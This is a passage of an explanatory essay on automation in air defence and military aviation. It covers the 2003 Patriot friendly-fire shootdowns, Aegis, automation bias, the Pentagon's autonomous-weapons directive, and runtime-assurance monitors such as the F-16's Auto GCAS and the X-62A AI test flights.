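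The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but its summary does not explain how they would have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder. The labelling criteria and the crew's decision to fire at once are more convincing factors. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But it is hard for a crew to wait while a missile appears to be heading for them. Narrower criteria would have protected the Tornado without requiring a working transponder, a data link or a crew willing to wait.

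The American investigation put more emphasis on the aircraft's role. The Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and was not negligent. British investigators also found that the crew had not broken the rules, but they criticised the rules themselves. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented their findings to Parliament, said there was no single cause. The public summary appeared almost fourteen months after the shootdown.

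### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby. The computer could still track and select targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system labelled as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

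The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots shot down Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 as he was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. There was no missile to intercept, and the Patriot interceptor, a newer type that turns on its own seeker as it nears its target, found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley believes the launch crew did not know for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

The standby rule was a reasonable way to contain mistakes, but bringing a launcher to ready, which was only a preparation in semi-automatic mode, amounted to permission to fire in automatic mode. NORAD's line tests had a similar weakness in 1980, when one corrupted digit could turn a routine message into a report of an attack. A separate "fire" command, or a prominent warning that the batteries were in automatic mode, could have made the difference clear to Patriot crews. Crews could also abort a Patriot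 in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considers the reprimand unfair and calls it hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

In the F-16 incident, the American fighter attacked a Patriot radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the fighter was responding to a Patriot system that had mistakenly tracked it. The Defense Science Board says only that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy one. The Patriot's error made the battery look like a threat to the pilot, and each side then had grounds for self-defence.

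### Two mistakes in millions of observations

Patriot did its main job well. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable one. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

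The board estimated that about 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, and fired each time, would have shot down two. A tester would need millions of realistic trials to detect such a low error rate. Because real missiles were so rare, two mistakes made friendly aircraft two of the eleven targets, or 18 per cent.

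For the same reason, a more accurate classifier would have helped less than it might seem. It could halve the number of mistakes, but a longer war or a busier sky could double them again. The safe corridors that the board recommended for returning aircraft instead keep them out of situations in which a wrong label leads to a launch.

### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. This contained further mistakes almost completely, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction harmed no one, and similar limits were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

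The Defense Science Board called for better sharing of the air picture, more control for operators, and repairs to Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in "many training exercises". The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch and trained crews on incidents like those of 2003. Instructors began teaching trainees to question the computer's labels. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system could be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen training much, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

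Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about the dangers of relying on automatic mode. *Machine Failing* (2024) finds a comparable gap between users and developers in an earlier Patriot accident, in which the computer had run continuously for so long that it tracked missiles less precisely. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for that long without restarting it. *Machine Failing* attributes military accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, to the way software is acquired and developed. On that view, retraining the crews comes too late to solve much of the problem.

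### Does Aegis put people in better control?

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships much as Patriot defends ground forces, but it gives commanders finer control over the automation. Kahn and colleagues describe several settings, called doctrines, that commanders can activate separately. One automatically queries IFF within a chosen area. Another labels aircraft by location, speed, course and IFF reply. A third removes false tracks, such as those caused by bad weather, from the display. "Auto SM" finds threats but leaves firing to a person. Only "Auto-Special" fires by itself at threats that meet set parameters, and a person can still halt it.

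Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence what it does. Setting rules in advance deals with part of this problem, because a commander who has an hour to think can set narrow criteria for one stretch of sea, and the system can then apply them in seconds. The RAF inquiry also wanted narrow local criteria in the Tornado's case. The Navy involves several sailors in identifying a track, even when the system could do it alone.

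The USS Vincennes case is a serious objection to the idea that this makes Aegis safe. In July 1988 the cruiser, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew read the data that way because they had come to expect an attacker. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

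The machine's reading was therefore correct, and people overruled it. Requiring a person to decide to fire could not contain the error, because the error was in that decision. An automatic comparison of the crew's reported altitude with the radar's measurement might have caught it. Designers could also let a safety system block the action, as some fighter aircraft do when they take control from the pilot to avoid a crash. But the sailors do not bear all the blame. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in a note that Navy research also pointed to the design of the Aegis display, and *Machine Failing* includes the Vincennes among its cases of flawed software development.

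The Navy's caution about its equipment, like the Army's trust, could lead crews to fire on friendly aircraft. A 1991 naval training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned crews that IFF might be malfunctioning and told them to have more units check a contact. But if time was short and the right reply did not come, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." That rule would also have endangered a Tornado with a failed transponder.

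The accidents do not show which system is safer overall. The Vincennes killed far more people than the Patriots did, but that is because it shot down an airliner. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked in similar conditions, which the CSET study does not include. The study also relies partly on manuals from 1987 and 1991 to describe how the two systems work. Both systems can identify tracks automatically and still leave firing to a person. Aegis also lets commanders switch on the parts of automatic identification one at a time, and the Navy assigns several sailors to the task. These two features give people more chances to catch a machine's mistake, but they do not do much to prevent a frightened crew from misreading a correct display.

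### What experiments show about automation bias

Controlled experiments support the idea that people check less when a machine is helping them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that announced important events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97 per cent of the same events for students without it, presumably because those without it had been watching the instruments themselves.

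Following an aid can do harm and still be worthwhile on average. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014) gave 26 British family doctors 20 imaginary prescribing cases each. The doctors chose a treatment, saw computer advice that was wrong in six of the cases, and could then change their choice. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1 per cent of all cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2 per cent, a net gain of about 8 percentage points. But the advice was wrong in only 156 of the 520 cases. If that wrong advice caused all the harmful changes, it overturned a correct decision in about one in six of the cases where it appeared.

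In an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that the bias varied with knowledge of AI. People with the least knowledge were slightly inclined to distrust AI, those with a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short familiarisation course could therefore make a crew more trusting without making them good at spotting errors.

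None of these experiments reproduces the conditions in a Patriot control station. Researchers have done very little behavioural work on automation bias in military settings, and fear could make a crew either more or less likely to accept what the screen shows. The accident reports are more informative. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong label. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He also doubts that better training is a complete answer to what an Army general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", because people are bad at staying alert through long periods in which nothing happens.

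### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Patriot meets that definition in automatic mode. A Department of Defense official called the directive's 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change".

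The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. Weapons must also complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

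Limits on time and area work best against a weapon that wanders or stays active too long. They would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery fired where and when its crew intended, and the only error was misidentifying the target. The duty to stop or ask is more relevant to the F/A-18. If the interceptor's designers had treated a missing target as a reason to stop, it could have destroyed itself when it found no ballistic missile at the expected location, instead of attacking the nearest aircraft.

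The directive also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and further tests after changes to the system. Officials must monitor whether a new design or environment requires more testing. Displays must show clearly what the system will do and what the operator has to do, information the tactical director lacked or forgot on 2 April. The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles, which call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

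Some autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for research takes part in the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition takes that place in the second. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, mission or intended environment restarts the process. Such a rule should cover changes like moving Safeguard's engagement logic from the edge of space to crowded airspace.

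But systems like Patriot and Aegis are probably exempt from the senior review. It does not cover supervised weapons that autonomously defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks, provided they target objects, not people. The general rules on design and testing still apply to these weapons, and officials must document why they are exempt. Even so, the weapons with the longest record of accidental shootdowns can be exempt from the most demanding check. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities altogether.

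It is hard to tell how much the senior review has achieved. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review for "urgent military need". According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. The public may never see these notices.

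### Pressure to loosen the rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the update was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would protect its own troops and allies if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) observed that the department had said little about how it had applied the existing directive.

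The deadline fell on 3 September. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met it, or whether it has waived the senior review for any weapon this year. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had deadlines for setting it up. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. These definitions determine which weapons go to the senior officials for review.

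According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". This is the same shift as switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

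### When missiles arrive faster than people can decide

The best argument for automatic fire is that an operator can't judge targets fast enough in a large attack. If 20 missiles will land within a minute and an operator needs 15 seconds to judge each one, the operator can deal with four and the other 16 get through. More operators help only if they can divide the targets without getting in one another's way. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that massed missile attacks require a high degree of automation, and he warns that operators who interfere too much can cause the defence to fail. The directive's exemption is based on the same reasoning.

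Patriot's automation was designed for a massed attack, but in Iraq it was running in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a month, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to deal with a single target. A commander could instead keep semi-automatic fire as the normal mode and allow automatic fire only when several sensors confirm a large attack, within a set area and for a set number of minutes. The switch would need its own safeguards, since a false picture of a massed attack, like the one on NORAD's screens in 1979, could turn on automatic fire.

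Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not be enough to protect friendly aircraft. Ballistic missiles fly differently from aircraft, so they are a natural class to automate, but a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 because of a false ballistic-missile track. Requiring confirmation from a second radar would remove many such tracks, but it would add a few seconds' delay and depend on a working data link.

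*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have withheld fire, but that power was of little use without training in false alarms or a view of the surrounding airspace. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. For a system like Patriot, certification could include a test with thousands of friendly aircraft, some with failed transponders, in which the crew sits through a quiet night before a false missile appears.

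## Fighter aircraft whose AI pilot can be overruled by a simpler system

A fighter diving at the ground may be two or three seconds from a crash, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. That is too little time to consult anyone, so the safeguard has to be automatic. The usual method is *runtime assurance*, in which a simple system checks the human or AI pilot's commands and takes control just before a crash becomes unavoidable.

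The method needs three parts. The *primary controller* flies the aircraft, and can be a pilot, an autopilot or an AI program. The *backup controller* can do very little, perhaps only level the wings and pull up. The *runtime monitor* predicts many times a second whether the backup could still save the aircraft if it took over a moment later. As long as it predicts that the backup could, it passes the primary controller's commands through unchanged.

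Engineers then have to prove that the monitor and the backup are safe, but not that the AI program is. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a long survey of the field co-written by Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), says that the proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This is attractive in civil aviation, where the rules allow the worst failures less than once in about a billion flight hours. A hundred aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year each would need 10,000 years to collect that many hours, and their developers would retrain the AI many times in that period.

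### From a sorting program to an aviation standard

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the best-known form of the idea, the *Simplex architecture*. An early account is Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" generalized the argument. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

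In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a programmer who has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small guard program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, then checks in one pass whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct however badly the fast program behaves.

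In flight, no quick check can establish whether a command to turn left is correct, so Simplex checks whether the aircraft would still be in a condition the backup could handle after obeying the command. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complex. Its secondary software uses control laws that had by then been in service on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the older control laws can stabilise it.

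The arrangement works only if the simple system is protected from the complex system's faults. Sha lists three things to verify: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple software, the simple software must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. If both programs share a processor, for example, an AI pilot that uses too much processing time could delay the pull-up by a second. One remedy his group was developing was to build the simple controller directly into a programmable chip, where a fault in the operating system can't affect it.

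ASTM International, a standards body, published the approach as standard practice F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only uncrewed aircraft and guided applicants on the evidence to give a civil aviation authority. Its successor, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to aircraft systems generally and presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at the design stage. It allows for functions that ASTM calls "unassured", including commercial products whose makers did not follow traditional aerospace processes. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that included people from Boeing, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the German Aerospace Center, have explained the reasoning behind a revision of the standard. F3269 is a civil standard,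 and military programmes may choose whether to follow it.

### When the backup has to take over

The mathematics starts with two sets of states. For an aircraft at height *z* above flat ground, descending at *v* metres per second, the first set contains every state in which it has not hit the ground (*z* > 0). The goal is to stay in this set, but checking only for that would be useless, because a crash can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but which no driver could stop in time.

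The second set contains only the states from which the backup can still prevent the crash. Suppose that the backup needs a reaction time *τ* before the pull-up begins, and that the pull-up then gives a net upward acceleration *a*. The aircraft loses *v* × *τ* metres during the reaction time and another *v*² / (2*a*) metres while the pull-up stops the descent. It is recoverable if

*z* > *vτ* + *v*² / (2*a*).

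The switching rule uses the second set. Before passing on a command, the monitor calculates the state the aircraft would be in one time step later. It passes the command on if that state is recoverable and otherwise hands control to the backup immediately. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, because either the next state passes the check or the backup flies the recovery that made the present state recoverable.

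Now put in some numbers. The aircraft descends at 150 m/s and the system reacts in 0.5 seconds. The backup pulls up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity, as the system on the F-16 does. Gravity cancels one of the five, which leaves 4 × 9.8 = 39.2 m/s² of net upward acceleration. The recovery uses

150 × 0.5 + 150² / (2 × 39.2) = 75 + 287 = 362 metres.

The monitor must act at 362 metres plus a margin. Part of the margin covers the aircraft's fall between checks, which is 15 metres if the monitor checks ten times a second. At 370 metres the aircraft can still recover, but by the next check it would be at 355 metres, which is too low, so the backup has to start at 370. The rest of the margin covers what the model leaves out, such as the time needed to roll the wings level, rising ground ahead and errors in the terrain map.

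The rate of descent affects the height needed for recovery more than reaction time does. If the aircraft descends twice as fast, the reaction still takes half a second, but recovery needs 1,298 metres (150 during the reaction and 1,148 to pull out), more than three and a half times as much as before. A fixed minimum height would therefore be either dangerously low for a steep dive or so high that it constantly interrupted shallow ones.

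A real aircraft flying over mountains has no simple formula like the one in this example. Designers can instead have the computer simulate the recovery during the flight and check whether the simulated path touches the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues call this an implicit method, and the F-16's system uses it. It works better in changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

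The simulation also allows the use of an unverified backup. A complicated planning program can propose an escape route, and the monitor accepts it only after simulating it to a safe end. If the planner later fails to find a new route, the aircraft follows the last one the monitor accepted.

### A smoother correction

Simplex switches abruptly from the AI's command to a full pull-up. If control returns to the AI as soon as the aircraft is recoverable, the AI may dive again, and the two controllers will alternate. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the danger has passed. Another is to use a *barrier function* to limit the AI's commands gradually as the danger grows.

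A barrier function *h* gives each state a number that is positive when the aircraft is recoverable, zero at the edge, and negative beyond it. For the diving aircraft, leaving out the reaction time to keep the algebra short, a suitable choice is

*h* = *z* − *v*² / (2*a*),

which is the height to spare after a full pull-up. At 500 metres and 150 m/s, *h* is 500 − 287 = 213 metres. The filter permits only those commands for which

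d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the spare height changes, and *α* is a function that rises with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The spare height is allowed to shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero.

To see what this requires of the AI, let *u* be the net upward acceleration it commands. Height falls at the rate *v*. But upward acceleration also reduces *v*, and with it the height that the recovery would need, at the rate *vu*/*a*. Together these give d*h*/d*t* = −*v* + *vu*/*a*. If the designer chooses *α*(*h*) = *kh*, where *k* is a constant, the rule becomes

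*u* ≥ *a* × (1 − *kh*/*v*).

The table gives the minimum upward acceleration that the filter would accept from an aircraft still descending at 150 m/s, for two values of *k*. "None" means the AI may keep descending at the same rate.

| Height | Spare height *h* | Required if *k* = 0.4 per second | Required if *k* = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | 413 m | None | None |
| 600 m | 313 m | 6.5 m/s² | None |
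| 500 m | 213 m | 16.9 m/s² | None |
| 400 m | 113 m | 27.4 m/s² | 9.7 m/s² |
| 300 m | 13 m | 37.8 m/s² | 35.8 m/s² |
| 287 m | 0 m | 39.2 m/s² | 39.2 m/s² |

The filter then selects the permitted command closest to the AI's command. With *k* = 0.4, if the AI commanded the aircraft to hold its descent at 500 metres, the filter would instead command a pull-up of 16.9 m/s², less than half of what Simplex would impose when it switched. However, the filter starts intervening sooner. With *k* = 1, it intervenes later and has to correct more sharply.

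The height itself would not work as *h*, because its rate of change at any instant is −*v*, whatever acceleration the AI commands at that instant. The rule therefore could not distinguish commands to allow from commands to block. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty of the method is finding an *h* that accounts for the aircraft's real limits.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft, and real aircraft do not behave exactly as modelled. Engineers can add a disturbance to the model, such as a downdraught of up to a stated strength, and require the inequality to hold for every disturbance within that limit. The proof does not cover a downdraught stronger than the limit.

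### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path of a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path, with a buffer, touches the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 270 m/s. A recorded voice told him to pull up and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues. In the simple model above, stopping a descent at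 270 m/s takes about 1,065 metres, or 3,500 feet.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its later F-16s in September 2014. In its first save, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Two other pilots passed out over the Nevada Test and Training Range, and the system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other. Both woke during the pull-up and helped finish the recovery, the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science.

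Sources differ on how many aircraft and pilots the system has saved. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, from the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement, since a conscious pilot might have pulled up in the last half-second, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious. The F-35 received the technology in 2019.

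These are counts of successes. Calculating how often Auto GCAS fails would also require the number of crashes in aircraft that had it and the number of times it pulled up for no reason. Crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground cause 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. Even if that estimate is right, the system can prevent only 73.5 per cent of all F-16 fatalities, which leaves more than a quarter. Hobbs and colleagues also give a figure of 98 per cent, but they call it the system's reliability, which is a different quantity.

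Some of the gaps are deliberate, and the designers accepted the risk of a crash in them. They ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Auto GCAS therefore doesn't activate when a subsystem it relies on has failed, during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre or has its nose at too steep an angle to the airflow. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

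Hobbs and colleagues say that ranking collision prevention last among the collision-avoidance system's priorities was critical to its acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection. In a 1995 study of what pilots would tolerate, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that an automatic pull-up would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

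In the worked example, the aircraft descends 225 metres in 1.5 seconds. In theory, a pull-up that starts between 362 and 587 metres would therefore be late enough not to annoy the pilot and early enough to save the aircraft. Pilots who want to fly very low can also select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection. The 1.5 seconds is a design criterion and does not measure how many needless pull-ups squadrons have had in service.

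The hardware also needs maintenance. In March 2026, avionics technicians at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico were still working on its components, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

### Machine-learning agents in the X-62A

In Auto GCAS, the primary controller is a person. DARPA gave that role to an AI in the X-62A, or VISTA, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their software into the aircraft in early December 2022 and flew it over several days. The programme's algorithms had previously fought F-16s only in computer simulations.

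The team made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Between flights, it changed a total of more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It began with defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16, then moved to attack and finally to nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base, though the test rules may have set a different minimum distance.

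Two pilots rode in the X-62A, watching its systems and switching between AI agents. They could disconnect the AI in a way that did not depend on the AI itself, but AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that they never had to do so during the dogfights. The Air Force had long barred machine learning from such flying because of the risk and the lack of independent control. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft during mock combat. FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls.

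A safety pilot is a weak backup in a nose-to-nose pass, though. If 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed, they would close a 2,000-foot gap in 1.1 seconds. In that time, the safety pilot would have to notice the mistake, decide to act, press the switch and fly the aircraft clear. To be useful, he would have to intervene well before the closest point, while the AI still appeared to be flying normally.

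The X-62A also has what AFRL calls a safety trip system. In engineering, a trip disconnects equipment that exceeds a set limit. An official said its design let the team change the agents after a flight and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness problems. Hobbs and colleagues claim this benefit for runtime assurance in general, because a safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI doesn't have to be replaced when the AI changes.

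Officials said the AI flew well, but they declined to tell Defense News (2024) how often it had beaten the human pilot. DARPA's programme manager said the purpose was to demonstrate safe testing, and by that measure the flights succeeded. But 21 flights are too few to establish how safe the agents were on their own. An agent with a 13 per cent chance of needing rescue on each flight would still complete 21 flights without a rescue about once in 20 attempts. The team also kept changing the software, so no single agent flew all 21.

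### The uncrewed combat aircraft of 2025 and 2026

The Air Force is now buying aircraft that have no safety pilot, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A had begun flight tests by the end of that October, and that the company emphasised how much of the flying was semi-autonomous.

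In early 2026 a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours under Collins Aerospace software while a person on the ground sent it mission-level commands (Taylor, *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*). The manufacturers of the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A both won production contracts in June. In July crews in Nevada practised refuelling and relaunching YFQ-44As and loaded them with inert air-to-air missiles (Military Embedded Systems, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026). In September the Air Force was preparing the aircraft for their first large exercise, Emerald Flag (Trevithick, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, 2026).

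In an October demonstration, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions, and the YFQ-44A's software worked out the manoeuvres. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* adds that the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all. An F-22 pilot busy with his own fight can tell such an aircraft where to go, but he can't also watch its height and speed.

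It is an open question whether these aircraft have a runtime-assurance system like the one on the F-16. On the YFQ-42A, the mission software and the flight controls are separate products that exchange data through a government-specified architecture. A natural place for a monitor is between the two, where it could check every command, whichever company's software sent it. Slides from Collins Aerospace, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), propose a similar approach, using the first edition of F3269 to contain machine-learning components so that any remaining unexpected behaviour does not affect safety. The slides predate the aircraft, so they are not evidence of what is installed.

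Some of the F-16's compromises would change in an uncrewed aircraft. With no pilot to annoy or injure, the monitor could intervene sooner and pull up more sharply, but nobody would be on board to switch it off if it were wrong. In formation flight, the hazards include other moving aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a wingman that must never come within 30 metres of its leader. A wingman 31 metres away could still breach that limit if it is closing too fast to turn aside, so the monitor needs the speed and heading of both aircraft.

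### A formula, a sensor and somewhere safe to go

Runtime assurance works very well at preventing crashes into the ground because the ground is an unusually easy hazard to avoid. The ground's position is known in advance, the system can calculate whether the aircraft is too low, and climbing is nearly always safe, though each of these conditions can fail.

Engineers can write a formula for avoiding terrain, other aircraft, the edge of a no-fly zone or forces that would damage a wing, but handling several of these at once is harder. A pull-up that avoids a hill might carry the aircraft across a border. Designers can give each hazard its own monitor and have the system deal with the most urgent first. This is easier to verify, but the aircraft may cross the border. Or they can build one monitor that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying every limit, which Hobbs and colleagues say performs better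 but requires much more money and time.

Faulty sensors can do more damage, because a monitor acting on bad data may itself cause an accident. If the navigation unit fails and the computer has incorrect data about the aircraft's orientation, an automatic recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS checks that its components are still sending signals and that their readings are within a reasonable range, and it does not intervene if either check fails.

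However, a sensor reading can be plausible but wrong. Suppose that in the worked example the sensor reports a descent of 120 m/s when the true figure is 150 m/s. The monitor calculates a recovery height of 60 + 184 = 244 metres and adds a generous margin of 100 metres, so the pull-up starts at 344 metres. The aircraft needs 362 metres, so it hits the ground still descending at about 38 m/s, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed. If the AI pilot uses the same faulty sensor, the AI will fly into the danger and the monitor will fail to detect it, which is a common-cause failure.

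Finally, the backup needs somewhere safe to take the aircraft. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop the way a ground robot can, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it fly in a circle that the computer has already found to be clear. That is a sensible degraded mode over a training range in Nevada, but over an enemy's air defences it makes the aircraft an easy target, and over the sea it works only until the fuel runs out. An enemy who knew the backup's rules could also exploit them, for example by flying straight at the uncrewed aircraft to make it break off.

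A runtime-assurance system also adds parts that can break. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller could do the job alone, or if nothing important depends on the outcome. They also warn that the primary controller must still be trustworthy to some degree. A good monitor would keep an aircraft safe even if its AI dived at the ground every few minutes, but the aircraft would spend much of the flight recovering from dives.

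### What could overrule a wrong identification?

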